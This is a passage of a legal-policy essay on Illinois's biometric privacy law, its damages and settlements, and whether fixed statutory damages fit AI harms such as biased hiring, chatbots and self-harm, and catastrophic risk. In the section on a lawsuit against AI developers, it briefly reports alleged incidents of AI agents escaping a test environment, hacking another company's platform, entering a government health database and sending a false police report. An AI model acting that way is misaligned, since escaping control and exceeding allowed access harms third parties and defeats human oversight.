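Both figures are for a small increase in x, starting from the level that is best for everyone. This rule differs from the earlier one, penalty = harm ÷ *p*. Calfee and Craswell show that the earlier rule gives the right fixed sum only when the company has two options, such as getting a signed release or not. Face software usually gives a company more than two options.

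Suppose an app groups photos by face and has 10,000 users in Illinois. The table gives invented figures for five things the company could do. Even asking account holders for consent leaves some risk, because other people in their photos haven't signed anything.

| Option | Cost to the company | Harm to people | Cost plus harm | Chance of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 90% |
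| Send a notice and add an off switch | $100,000 | $600,000 | $700,000 | 70% |
| Ask account holders for consent | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | 40% |
| Ask for consent and keep templates on the phone | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 | 20% |
| Remove the feature in Illinois | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | 0% |

Asking for consent is best overall because it has the lowest total of cost and harm, but whether the company does so depends on the damages it would owe. At $400,000, doing nothing is cheapest, with an expected cost of $360,000 (90 percent of $400,000). At $1 million, the company asks for consent. At $2 million, it also keeps the templates on the phone, which is more care than the benefit to users justifies. At $10 million, which is BIPA's lower sum of $1,000 for each of 10,000 users, it removes the feature.

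The earlier rule would set the damages at $500,000 ($200,000 of harm ÷ 0.4). That is too low here because asking for consent would cost the company an expected $500,000, while doing nothing would cost it only $450,000.

Now suppose a court has ruled that consent from account holders is enough and that anything less breaks the law. The company asks for consent whenever the damages exceed $300,000, even if they reach $10 million. Very large damages do little harm to companies that want to comply when the duty is clear, but when it is vague, they can lead companies to drop a feature that most users would have agreed to.

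The law can also be so vague that taking care barely lowers the chance of liability. Suppose that chance is 55 percent for a company that does nothing, and 52, 50 and 48 percent for the three middle options. None of those three is ever the cheapest. The company does nothing if the damages are below about $2.2 million and removes the feature if they are higher.

Calfee and Craswell also found that companies may take too much care or too little even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Fear of risk pushes companies towards too much care, and small employers have good reason for that fear under BIPA because an award could ruin them.

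Companies may prefer a strict rule to an unclear one. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that when a standard becomes vaguer, a company gains little by adjusting its level of care but loses directly from the greater risk that a regulator will disapprove. They are therefore not surprised that large corporations lobby for clarity and accept less favourable rules to get it. A 2017 summary of the paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog adds that vagueness harms companies in this way when worse violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. That condition holds only loosely for BIPA, because private lawyers also choose cases based on the size of the class and the ease of proof.

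### Products and features missing from Illinois

Sony's robot dog, Aibo, uses a camera in its nose to recognise members of the household and treat them differently. When it went on sale in the United States in September 2018, Sony Electronics stated in *Sony's Limited First Litter Edition aibo is Now Available for Purchase* (2018) that it was "not for sale or use in the State of Illinois". On a support page quoted by Trusted Reviews, Sony explained that Aibo's face data "may constitute" biometric information under Illinois law, which would bring legal obligations.

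BIPA allows a product like Sony's robot dog if the company gets consent, although news headlines called its absence from Illinois a ban. Justin Kay, a lawyer quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Want This Cute Robot Dog?* (2018), said that complying was "not particularly complicated". That is true for an employer with a list of its staff, but less so for Sony, which has no practical way to get signed releases from dinner guests or the neighbours' children before the robot sees them. Leaving Illinois also cost Sony little, since it probably expected to sell few $2,900 robot dogs there.

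Makers of home security cameras had a similar problem with visitors. Packet Storm's *Aibo's dark side* says that Illinois law limited access to face recognition in these cameras. Google's camera brand, Nest, did not offer its familiar-face alerts in Illinois. In 2018, Google also blocked a feature there that matched users' selfies with paintings.

These withdrawals serve part of the law's purpose, because nobody can steal a template that a company never made. But legislators chose to require consent for face scans rather than ban them, so that people could decide for themselves. The withdrawals take that choice away from people such as an Illinois resident who would sign a release for a robot dog but cannot buy one.

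Withdrawal also makes it less likely that a court will clarify the law. Sony was unsure whether its face data counted, but no lawsuit tested the question because nobody can sue over a scan that never happened. In February 2024, Sony Electronics (2024) announced a new edition of Aibo that was still unavailable in Illinois and, by then, also in Baltimore.

### Facebook's deleted templates and Meta's smart glasses

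Facebook had too many users in Illinois to leave the state, and it changed its product in stages. It stopped suggesting tags in 2019, after the Illinois lawsuit, according to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*. The settlement then limited face recognition in Illinois. In November 2021, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) announced that the company would shut the system down everywhere and delete more than a billion face templates, roughly 145 times the number of people in the Illinois class.

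The templates belonged to people who had opted in. BIPA allows a company to keep templates from people who have properly consented, so Facebook seems to have gone well beyond its legal duty. However, a court might have found its opt-in screen too vague to count as a written release. The change also made Facebook's automatic photo descriptions less useful to blind people. The descriptions had named the people shown in about 4 percent of photos, but afterward they could give only the number of people.

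It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the lawsuit. Pesenti, then the company's head of AI, did not mention it. He cited "growing societal concerns" and said that regulators had yet to provide clear rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, could also claim some credit, because it had complained to the FTC about Facebook's face recognition in 2011 and 2018 (EPIC, 2021). The Washington Post's *Facebook's facial recognition decision spurred by regulation, privacy concerns* (2021) cites a person familiar with the company's discussions, who said that some executives wanted to get ahead of the privacy laws that states, cities and foreign governments were adopting. Of those laws, only BIPA had cost Facebook $650 million, but the worldwide deletion suggests that the company was thinking about more than Illinois.

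The change was not permanent either. Facebook kept DeepFace, the facial recognition software it had developed, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). Pesenti also wrote that the company would keep exploring face recognition on people's own devices, and promised to "continue to be public about intended use".

In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put face-recognition code into the companion app for its smart glasses (Mehrotra and Cameron, *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, 2026). The feature, known inside Meta as NameTag, was meant to identify people the wearer looked at. The app was on more than 50 million phones, but Meta had not switched the feature on. Meta removed the code the day after the report and called the feature exploratory (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls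 facial recognition code*, 2026).

The press got the code removed in a day, while the first Illinois lawsuit took four years to end tag suggestions. But neither seems to have kept Meta away from face recognition for long, and new lawsuits have followed. Kimery (2026), in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, reports a September suit that accuses Meta of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photos for the glasses. In a proposed class action over training AI on facial data, Meta has argued that BIPA does not apply to it because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. The Seventh Circuit's August ruling on BIPA's financial exemption does not obviously help Meta, because it concerned a vendor checking customers' identities.

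### Consent forms

The usual response from employers was paperwork. Many settlements also required it.

A signed release informs workers, but it gives them little choice if their job depends on signing, and it does not prevent leaks. To prevent leaks, the company has to delete old fingerprints on schedule and protect the rest, and workers cannot see whether it does. An employer could collect a signature from everyone, remove its largest legal risk, and still leave the fingerprints of people who quit years ago on a poorly secured server. Employers that went back to swipe cards or PINs removed the danger.

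Nobody appears to have published a study of how many Illinois companies comply with BIPA, or how much they have spent on protecting biometric data because of it. The fall in new lawsuits since 2024 is poor evidence of compliance, because that year's amendment made each case worth less to the lawyers who bring them. BIPA requires a public retention policy, so researchers could search archived websites for these policies before and after the 2019 Rosenbach ruling, and compare Illinois employers with similar ones in Indiana. This would show whether companies published policies, but finding out whether they delete the data would require inspecting their servers.

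### Settlements as working rules

Companies can learn their duties from settlements, which is the strongest reply to the worry that settlements leave those duties undefined. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog made this argument about the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). They found that the agency had issued more than 170 privacy complaints since the late 1990s. Nearly all of them had ended in settlements, and only one had produced a judicial opinion. Yet they considered the FTC a stronger influence on American privacy practice than almost any statute.

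Solove and Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements worked like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes a complaint describing what the company did wrong and an order setting out what it must now do. The public has 30 days to comment. An order binds only the company that signs it, but the agency tries to treat similar cases alike, and its staff cite earlier orders in internal memos when proposing new ones. A former FTC official told Solove and Hartzog that lawyers in private practice "analyze literally every word of the complaint and order". They found that vague standards such as reasonable security became more specific over time.

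*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* disputes the comparison with courts. It argues that the agency's procedures differ so much from a lawsuit that its rules on data security probably differ from those judges would have developed. Solove and Hartzog accepted part of the criticism, conceding that outsiders cannot file arguments before a settlement is reached and that companies may settle to avoid publicity when they could have won. A former head of consumer protection at the FTC also told them that his staff would not bring a close case over data security. Companies could therefore learn from the orders which practices were clearly unacceptable, but they could learn less about borderline ones.

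Private settlements resemble FTC settlements in several ways. Companies admit nothing in either kind, and most that settle with the FTC also pay nothing. Class action settlements are public, and a judge has to approve them. Lawyers study them closely too, as the law firm Bradley did when it compared 15 BIPA settlements.

The main difference between FTC orders and private settlements is who brings the next case. A company that copies the terms of an FTC order can expect the FTC not to sue, because the same agency makes that decision. Copying the terms of Google's BIPA settlement gives no such assurance, because another law firm with another client can read the statute differently and sue anyway. Private plaintiffs also publish complaints, but they write them to win money from one defendant and have no reason to be consistent with earlier complaints or to describe what a careful company should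 have done.

FTC orders and BIPA settlements also differ in content. More than half of the 154 FTC orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed had terms lasting 20 years, and some required a detailed privacy programme with regular outside audits. BIPA settlements mostly require companies to pay money, and any terms on conduct tend to repeat the statute. The ACLU's agreement with Clearview is closer to an FTC order, but its terms fit Clearview's unusual business.

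Private settlements establish a price fairly well, about $1,000 per worker for an employer without releases. That is almost as good as a rule for time clocks, because the employer already knows what it should have done. But a price can mislead companies that make or use face software. After Facebook settled for $650 million, a company might have concluded that every numerical representation of a face falls under BIPA, but the Ninth Circuit later ruled otherwise in Zellmer.

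The FTC's record on face recognition is not clearly better. In 2011, the year of EPIC's first complaint, Facebook agreed to an FTC order that required a privacy programme and independent audits, but it kept suggesting tags for another eight years.

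## How harms from AI differ from the taking of a fingerprint or face scan

An employer that scanned its workers' fingers for a time clock without getting signed releases can tell what it did wrong and roughly what it will owe, for five reasons. The violations can be counted, either by scan or by worker. The payroll lists the people affected. The duty is to get a signed form, which either exists or does not. One company usually chose the clock and ran it. And the injury, losing the chance to refuse, happens at the breach, so nobody has to trace what happened to the fingerprint later.

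The table compares the clock with four uses of AI on each of these features.

| Case | What one violation might be | Who was wronged | The duty | Who is responsible | When the injury occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint clock | One worker scanned without a release | Workers on the payroll | Get a signed form | Usually the employer | At the scan |
| Face dataset used for training | One person's face measured | People in the photos, often unnamed | Get a signed form | Whoever gathered, measured or trained on the photos | When someone measures the face |
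| Hiring system that screens out a group | One biased rejection, or one applicant scored | Some members of a known group | Avoid unjustified disparities | The employer, the software maker or both | When bias causes a rejection |
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | One message, conversation or user | A known person | Reasonable care | The developer, and sometimes a separate app company | Often after many conversations |
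| Large-scale harm that has not happened | Nothing obvious | Possibly everyone | Disputed | Several developers | Not yet |

### A face dataset used for training

Training face recognition on people's photos is the closest of the four to BIPA's original subject, and early rulings have applied the consent duty to it. But violations are still hard to count. Suppose a dataset holds three photos of the same woman, and a company trains four models on it. That could be one violation (one person), three (photos), four (models) or 12 (each photo in each model), so at $1,000 each she might claim from $1,000 to $12,000. The one-recovery limit of 2024 suggests the lowest figure. But that limit applies separately to each recipient of a disclosure, so if the dataset's creator sent her face measurements to 200 research groups, she might claim $200,000.

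Finding the victims is harder than counting the violations. To claim over IBM's dataset, for example, people would have to discover that they were in it and show a connection to Illinois. The problem mostly disappears when a company uses data from its own workers, because it can check its staff records. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), a study of federal court opinions, describes a suit by teachers who said the tutoring company VIPKid had used their facial geometry to train face recognition without permission.

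BIPA's approach fits text and ordinary photographs less well, because the law does not cover them. A person whose posts helped train a chatbot would also struggle to prove a loss, because the chatbot would be about as good without them, even though it could not exist without everyone's posts together. A fixed sum could solve the problem of proving a loss, but a law would first have to establish that using the posts was wrong.

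### A hiring system that screens out a group

Suppose 1,000 women apply for jobs through a screening program and it rejects 800 of them. An expert shows that an unbiased program would have rejected 700. About 100 women therefore missed an interview because of bias, but perhaps nobody can say which 100, because two equally fair programs can rank the same applicants differently.

A law could make the company pay $1,000 to every rejected woman, for a total of $800,000, although only 100 of them lost anything. It could instead make the company divide $100,000 among all 800. That total would match the harm the company did, but each woman would get $125, including the 700 whom a fair program would also have rejected. The law professor David Rosenberg proposed a similar rule in 1984 for people exposed to toxic chemicals, where statistics can show that a product caused extra cancers but not which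 ones. A law closer to BIPA would make the company pay all 1,000 women, on the theory that being scored by a biased program is itself the wrong.

Defining the duty is harder than counting the victims. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate screening program would advance 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's. To advance 40 people from each group, the program would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women.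 An employer may defend such a gap by showing that its criteria matter for the job, so a court has to examine the job as well as the program.

Responsibility for a hiring program may also be shared between the employers, who choose the criteria and make the offers, and the software company that builds it. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge in California let applicants sue the software company on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval to a group claim that could cover hundreds of millions of applicants, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026).

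In one respect, software makes a group claim easier. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class because thousands of store managers had used their own judgement about pay and promotion. If a single program had ranked all the candidates, the women's lawyers could have tested it, and the result would have been evidence for every claim.

### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

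Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. The victim in these cases is known, but it is hard to decide what the company did wrong and how often. A teenager may exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot over several months. Only a few might mention suicide, and the most damaging reply might be an affectionate one that discourages the teenager from talking to a parent. If each message counted as a violation, the damages would depend on how much the teenager typed.

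A chatbot's replies also vary, even when users type the same thing. Suppose users raise self-harm in a million conversations a year, and the chatbot replies dangerously in 0.1 percent of them. If every dangerous reply breaks the law, the developer commits 1,000 violations a year, however hard it has tried to prevent them. An employer with a fingerprint clock, by contrast, can eliminate its violations by giving workers the required forms. Treating every dangerous reply as a violation would at least reward a developer for halving the rate. A standard of reasonable care would instead require a court to decide whether 0.1 percent was too high and what further testing would have achieved.

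A fixed sum is also poorly suited to a death. It helps when a loss is small or hard to prove. A bereaved family's loss is large and obvious, but its cause is hard to prove because the teenager may also have been ill, bullied or isolated. Curl and Rozenshtein add that it is hard to distinguish addiction from heavy use, and that the companies often hold the only data on how people behave on their services. A law could avoid the question of cause by awarding $1,000 to everyone who received a dangerous reply, but most of the money would go to people who weren't harmed and very little to the family.

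A statute can reduce parts of the problem to a checklist. For example, a court can easily check whether a company displayed a crisis helpline, and some chatbot statutes now include duties of this kind.

### When a breach counts as an injury

Even if a law defines the violation clearly, a court may refuse to hear a claim from someone who was not injured. The main federal precedents concern another law with fixed damages, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A company that wilfully breaks that law's rules is liable for $100 to $1,000 per consumer.

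In Spokeo v. Robins (2016), Thomas Robins sued a people-search website whose profile of him wrongly listed him as married and wealthy, with a graduate degree. The US Supreme Court held that Congress can create a right to sue, but that a plaintiff still needs a "concrete" injury. A company could break a procedural rule without hurting anyone, for example by publishing the wrong postal code. The court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which found in 2017 that the errors about Robins were serious enough to count as a concrete injury.

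TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) made the test stricter. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, using only first and last names. It wrongly flagged 8,185 people in the class as possible matches. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue, and the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those people could claim damages for the false alerts. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the majority compared to leaving a defamatory letter in a desk drawer. The Court also held that an imminent and substantial risk of future harm can justify a court order to prevent the harm, but does not by itself justify damages.

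An unused hiring score resembles the unsent letter in a desk drawer that the Supreme Court described in TransUnion as harming no one. An applicant whom the program rejected has a concrete injury, but one who was scored and then hired probably does not, unless the law protects something more than the job, such as privacy. Claims over face templates have done better because TransUnion allows claims for intangible injuries that resemble ones American courts have long recognised, including invasion of privacy. The Ninth Circuit had relied on that resemblance in the Facebook case two years before TransUnion.

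State courts do not have to follow the federal rule. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, pointed out that people shut out of federal court might take their federal claims to state court. Illinois seemed a good place to try this after *Rosenbach*, until the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Fausett v. Walgreen Co.* in 2025.

In 2019 Calley Fausett loaded money onto a prepaid card at a Walgreens pharmacy in Phoenix. Her receipt showed ten of the card's 16 digits, and federal law allows no more than the last five. Nobody stole her identity, and she kept the receipt in a filing cabinet. A lower court certified a nationwide class of about 1.6 million customers. Their statutory damages would have totaled between $160 million and $1.6 billion. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed by a 6–0 vote.

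The Illinois court distinguished two kinds of standing. Where a statute specifies who may sue, a plaintiff has to meet its conditions. BIPA does this by giving a right of action to "any person aggrieved". Otherwise, the ordinary rule requires a concrete injury. The credit reporting law makes a violator "liable to that consumer" but does not expressly give the consumer a right to sue, so Fausett needed a concrete injury. An increased risk of identity theft was not enough for a claim for money.

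This is a fine distinction, because a law that makes a company liable to a consumer seems to be written so that the consumer can sue. But it could affect many other laws. The law firm Troutman (2025) points out that federal statutes on debt collection, mortgages and lending have similar wording. A lawyer quoted by Bott (2025), in *Top Illinois Decisions Of 2025*, thought the word "aggrieved" still set BIPA claims apart. But the court said it "need not determine" whether people suing under a statute like BIPA must also show a concrete injury. Rosenbach had held that a violation is enough, so a change seems unlikely, but a lawyer quoted by Bott thought it significant that the court left the question open.

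An AI law that Illinois courts will apply should state who may sue. Plaintiffs in federal court must still show a concrete injury, however the law is worded.

### A catastrophe that has not happened

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). One of the nonprofits, Public Citizen, also represented the objectors to the Clearview settlement.

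The nonprofits relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal term for activities that endanger the community. No court had ruled on the claims by 13 November.

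Counting the violations in a year of work on self-improving AI would be hard. The nonprofits can avoid that problem because private plaintiffs under this law can obtain court orders and the return of their money, but not damages. A judge would still have to decide where lawful development ends, and the general ban on unfair practices gives little guidance on that.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes company leaders as evidence of the danger, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the risk but weaker evidence that the harm is imminent, and they do not establish what a careful developer would do differently.

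The complaint also describes events that have already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. Other AI models gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are more like the taking of a fingerprint, since each has a date and a victim who can add up the losses, but the victims are not the ones suing.

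That could make standing hard to establish, even in state court. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association meet this test by counting the staff time it spent responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits might make a similar argument, but a person who fears a catastrophe and has lost nothing could not.

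Fixed damages would not work well here even if legislators created them. Suppose a project has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or $1 billion at $10 million per life. A law could in principle charge the developer that much every year, but experts' estimates of that chance differ enormously. If the developer were instead charged only after the catastrophe, the damages would be $10 trillion, which no company could pay. A developer that can lose no more than its own value has too little reason to avoid a larger harm. The complaint cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

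Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules imposed in advance, such as licences and testing requirements, are more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse. But such rules require someone to predict the harm, and a wrong prediction may block useful work. BIPA is also meant to prevent harm, but its drafters had a specific precaution in mind.

### Proof, contracts and free speech

A worker can prove without hiring an engineer that an employer took a fingerprint without a signed release. Proving that a hiring program is biased may require records of everyone it scored, a copy of the version used at the time and experts to test it. If the tests cost $500,000, a class of 10,000 applicants can pay for them at $50 each, but one applicant with a $5,000 claim cannot. Class actions therefore matter even more for claims about AI than for claims about fingerprint time clocks.

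Terms of service that require arbitration instead of a class action bind the chatbot users who accepted them, but not strangers whose photos ended up in a training dataset. Those strangers may therefore have an easier route to a public ruling than the users do.

Online platforms can also defend themselves with section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects them from liability for what other people post. In Force v. Facebook (2019), victims of terrorist attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended the attackers' propaganda. A federal appeals court held that section 230 barred the claims, so no court decided whether the recommendations had caused any harm. A chatbot company has a weaker case for this protection because its own system generates the replies.

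An AI company sued over what its chatbot says may have a stronger free-speech defence than Clearview had. Clearview argued that the US Constitution protected its analysis of public photos, but an Illinois judge rejected the argument in 2021 in the ACLU's suit. Making a face template is mostly conduct, and BIPA regulates it regardless of any opinion the company wants to express. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a user regulates words more directly. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts have already blocked laws in California and Hawaii against misleading political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) because the laws could also deter parody and satire.

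### Which AI disputes reach a federal judge

Yu and Hutson's study, published in July 2026, is the best available evidence on how these obstacles affect litigation. They searched a government archive for federal court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in their first ten pages. They found 727, dated between 2006 and April 2026, and removed 168 in which AI was not central. They developed the categories by reading samples and used the AI model GPT-5 to label the rest. Human reviewers checked 50 of the labels by topic and found strong agreement.

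The table gives their counts. The last column leaves out opinions about the use of AI in the legal process itself, most of which concern lawyers or litigants who filed AI-written documents.

| Subject of the opinion | Opinions | Share of the other 342 |
|---|---|---|
| AI used in legal proceedings | 217 | not included |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
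| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 11% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 6% |
| Unfair competition | 18 | 5% |

The researchers then compared these opinions with almost 1,000 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26 percent of the incidents but matched no category of opinion. Intellectual property accounted for 135 opinions but only two roughly comparable incidents. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15 percent of incidents. Yu and Hutson put the comparable share of court opinions at 4.7 percent, based on a total of 469 opinions, which does not match their count of 559. Leaving out the opinions on legal proceedings raises the share to 6.4 percent, still far below the share of incidents.

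Yu and Hutson conclude that the AI cases that reach the courts depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing laws recognise. Plaintiffs often sue over data collection, missing disclosures or false advertising, because they can bring those claims without explaining how a system works, and the claims sometimes carry statutory damages. This fits BIPA's history. Of the 25 opinions about biometric identification, 23 concerned privacy.

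Their explanation for the shortage of discrimination cases, that plaintiffs often have to prove an intent to discriminate, is less convincing. That is true of claims under the Constitution, but since 1971 the main federal law on job discrimination has also let workers challenge unintended disparities. The cost of proof and the difficulty of identifying who was harmed seem at least as important.

Written opinions are also an imperfect measure of litigation. A single lawsuit can produce several opinions, while one that settles early may produce none. The study leaves out state courts and arbitration, and its search terms miss opinions that refer only to an "algorithm". The incident database is biased towards events that somebody reported, and one entry may involve a single person or millions. The comparison therefore shows which kinds of harm judges rarely write about, but not how many injured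 people went without a remedy.

### AI harms that are as easy to count as scans

Some harms from AI can be tied to a single event and a particular person. When a customer phones a restaurant and an AI system takes the order, the caller can be traced, and the restaurant either asked for consent to record or did not. California's wiretap law provides $5,000 per violation. ZwillGen reports that claims under the law survived early challenges in cases against ConverseNow, which makes a system for taking restaurant orders, and the health care company VITAS. But in a case over calls to dental offices, a court sided with the companies under the federal wiretap law's exception for the ordinary course of business. Although the calls are easy to count, judges disagree about what the wiretap laws cover, as they do with BIPA.

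A sexual deepfake of a real person also fits the model. The image is discrete, the person in it can usually be identified, and she either agreed to it or did not. Making or sharing the image injures her even if she suffers no later loss, such as losing a job. It is harder to identify who should pay, because an anonymous user may have made the image with one company's app and posted it on another's platform. If 1,000 people share it, a court must also decide whether each share is a separate violation, much as it must with repeated scans.

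Even hiring software can lead to countable claims if the law forbids a practice rather than an outcome. Massachusetts bars employers from requiring lie detector tests. In Baker v. CVS, a job applicant argued that the pharmacy chain had broken that law by using software that assessed honesty in video interviews. On that theory, everyone who took the interview has the same claim, whether or not they got the job. Other plaintiffs argue that AI hiring scores are consumer reports, according to ZwillGen. If so, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice and consent rules would apply, along with its fixed damages. In an Illinois state court, though, those plaintiffs would face the same problem as Fausett.

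These examples are good evidence against the claim that AI is too complicated for fixed damages. Legislators can often find an event that is easy to count, such as an undisclosed recording or a missing notice, but that event may have little to do with the harm. Much of what BIPA protects is consent to a fingerprint scan, so a signed release achieves much of the law's purpose. But an employer could tell every applicant that a program will score them, collect every signature and still reject qualified women.

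## AI laws that let individuals sue, and laws that leave enforcement to the state

Several states have chatbot laws that focus on violations that are easy to count, such as a missing notice or a missed reminder to take a break. California's first such law took effect in January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three let users sue, but for different sums. The table compares them with Adam's Law, which California enacted in September 2026 to replace part of its first statute, and with a New York law that the attorney general enforces.

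| Law | Who may sue | Sum | How it is counted | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Anyone a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater | Per violation, undefined | AI notice, self-harm protocol, break reminders for known minors | January 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Anyone a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater | Per violation, undefined | Similar, plus limits on emotional manipulation of minors | January 2027 |
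| Washington HB 2225 | Anyone who loses money or property; the attorney general | Actual damages, which a court may triple | By the loss | Similar to Oregon's | January 2027 |
| California Adam's Law | Harmed children and their parents; public prosecutors | Families: actual damages. Prosecutors: up to $5,000 or $15,000 | Families: by the loss. Prosecutors: per child, for each violation | Crisis response, time limits, measures against harmful replies | Mostly July 2027 |
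| New York companion law | The attorney general | Up to $15,000 | Per day | AI notice, self-harm protocol | November 2025 |

### California's SB 243, clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The word "capable" could bring in a general assistant sold for office work if people treat it as a friend, and the exception for productivity tools protects only bots used for nothing else. The duties fall on the "operator", whoever makes the platform available in California. An app company that rents its AI model from a larger developer is clearly an operator, but a court would have to decide whether the developer is one too.

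The first duty is to tell users that the chatbot is not human, if "a reasonable person" would otherwise be misled. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion presumably knows this on the first day, so the operator could argue that it never owed a notice. A court would have to decide whether to apply the test at the first message or after hundreds of messages, and whether the reasonable person is an average adult or a lonely 13-year-old.

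The second duty is the most important and the hardest to interpret. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it "maintains a protocol" for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users in danger to a crisis line. In the earlier example, where a chatbot replies dangerously 1,000 times a year, the operator may have complied if the duty is to have a protocol, but it has broken the law 1,000 times if the duty is to prevent the content.

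The first reading fits the words better, because legislators chose the verb "maintains". But a protocol that never worked would hardly be one "for preventing" anything, so a court would probably require some minimum quality, and the parties would need experts to argue about where to set it. The operator must also publish "details" of the protocol, but legislators did not specify how many.

Three more duties apply when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. It must disclose that the user is talking to AI, take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit images and suggestions, and, during "continuing" interactions, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An operator that avoids learning its users' ages may escape all three duties, unless a court treats obvious signs of youth as knowledge.

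Damages for missed reminders depend on how a court counts violations. A 14-year-old who chats for seven hours should get two reminders. If she gets none on 100 such days, that makes 200 violations, worth $200,000 at $1,000 each, unless a court treats them as a single violation. A dinner break might also restart the three hours. SB 243 has no equivalent of the one-recovery limit that Illinois added to BIPA in 2024.

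Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors and, from July 2027, report their crisis referrals to the state each year. A late report seems unlikely to injure anyone, which matters because the clause on lawsuits requires an injury.

Under that clause of SB 243, a person can sue if she "suffers injury in fact as a result of" a violation. The 14-year-old would have to show that she was harmed and that the missing reminders caused the harm, perhaps by proving that she would have stopped if reminded. She could then claim the $1,000 without proving how large the harm was. Under BIPA, she could sue over a missing release without showing any further harm.

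The phrase "injury in fact" comes from federal standing law, and a California court would have to decide how closely to follow the federal cases. Legislators did not add the requirement in the state's Unfair Competition Law that the plaintiff have lost money or property, so they seem to have allowed suits over emotional harm. The fixed sum would then be most useful to someone with a modest injury, such as a user distressed to learn that a supposed human friend was software.

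Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue drew attention to the possibility of large claims. The injury requirement should keep most claims well below the totals reached under BIPA, because each class member may have to prove their own harm and what caused it.

SB 243 also sets no deadline for suing. California generally allows one year for claims for a statutory penalty and three for other liabilities created by statute, so a court may have to decide whether the $1,000 is a penalty. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a similar question about BIPA 15 years after that law passed.

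By early December 2026, no court appeared to have interpreted SB 243. The chatbot suits described in *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a midyear review by the law firm Alston & Bird, rely on older law, mainly negligence and product liability. In one, an insurer accused a developer of practising law without a licence after its chatbot allegedly drafted 44 court filings. One reason for the lack of SB 243 cases is probably that many of the known deaths occurred before the law took effect.

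### Oregon, Washington and New Hampshire

Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) lets plaintiffs recover the greater of actual damages or "$1,000 for each violation", although some summaries, including Alston & Bird's, describe it as allowing only actual damages. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that the law does not define a violation, so one user's claims could accumulate.

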